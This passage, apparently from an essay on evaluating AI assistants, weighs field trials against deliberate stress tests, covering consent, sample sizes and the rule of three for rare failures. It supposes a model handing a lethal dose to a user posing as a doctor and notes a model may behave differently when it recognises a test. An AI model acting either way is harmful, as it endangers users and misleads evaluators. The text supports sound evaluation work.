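Testing in use raises problems that a text test avoids, including the need for consent. Companies often run A/B tests without telling each user, which may be acceptable for the colour of a button but not for medical advice. Asking for consent can make the results less representative, because people who agree may be more confident with technology than those who refuse. Silent running raises ethical questions too, because it uses patients' records. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that an ethics board should normally review it. The kidney researchers found that patients did not fully understand how the AI would be used in their care.

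A field test also exposes people to the harm it is meant to detect. Researchers can reduce this risk by filtering dangerous replies, as Luettgau and colleagues did, or by setting a rule in advance for when to stop. Some tests would be wrong even with these precautions, such as randomly assigning suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, however useful the result.

Delay matters because newer models can appear before a trial ends, as they did during Active Site's trial. As with new drugs, people who would have benefited also go without while they wait.

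Real outcomes are also noisy. Suppose 70% of patients avoid risky drugs with the current assistant. A clinic would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%, and about 33,000 in each group for an improvement to 71%. A small clinic will never reach the larger number, and it may learn more from a quicker, less variable measure that somebody has already checked. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) argues that the best stand-in measure depends on the size of the experiment, because a larger experiment can use a noisier measure that follows the long-term outcome more closely.

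### Failures too rare to wait for

Field tests are weakest where failures are both rare and disastrous. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n cases without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three" in statistics).

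Gong, Liggett and colleagues surveyed users of a new version of Copilot, and none of the 25 who replied thought the suggestions had got worse. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/25, or 12%, and the exact calculation gives 11.3%, so about one user in nine could still think the suggestions had got worse. The bound accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that unhappy users ignored the survey.

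Testing for rarer failures soon requires an impractical number of conversations. After a million conversations without a failure, a developer could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 333,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have about 300 failures daily. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure, or about 47 million if one failure occurred.

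The grader also has to be very accurate. If it misses half of all failures, the developer needs 60 million conversations instead of 30 million. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have to read 30,000 flagged conversations out of those 30 million to be sure that none was a real failure.

A stress test avoids this problem by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a user who claims to be a doctor and asks for a lethal dose, and the model provides it 10% of the time, for an overall failure rate of one in ten million. A tester who writes such requests directly has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 independent attempts (1 − 0.9³⁰), without harming anyone. The developer can then estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the rate in the test by an estimate of how often such requests arise.

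That estimate may be poor, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Monitoring can supply situations testers didn't think of, and a near miss in one real conversation can become hundreds of test prompts for the next model. For the most serious dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, developers can't wait to learn from a real case, so they have to rely on text stress tests and carefully limited studies with people.
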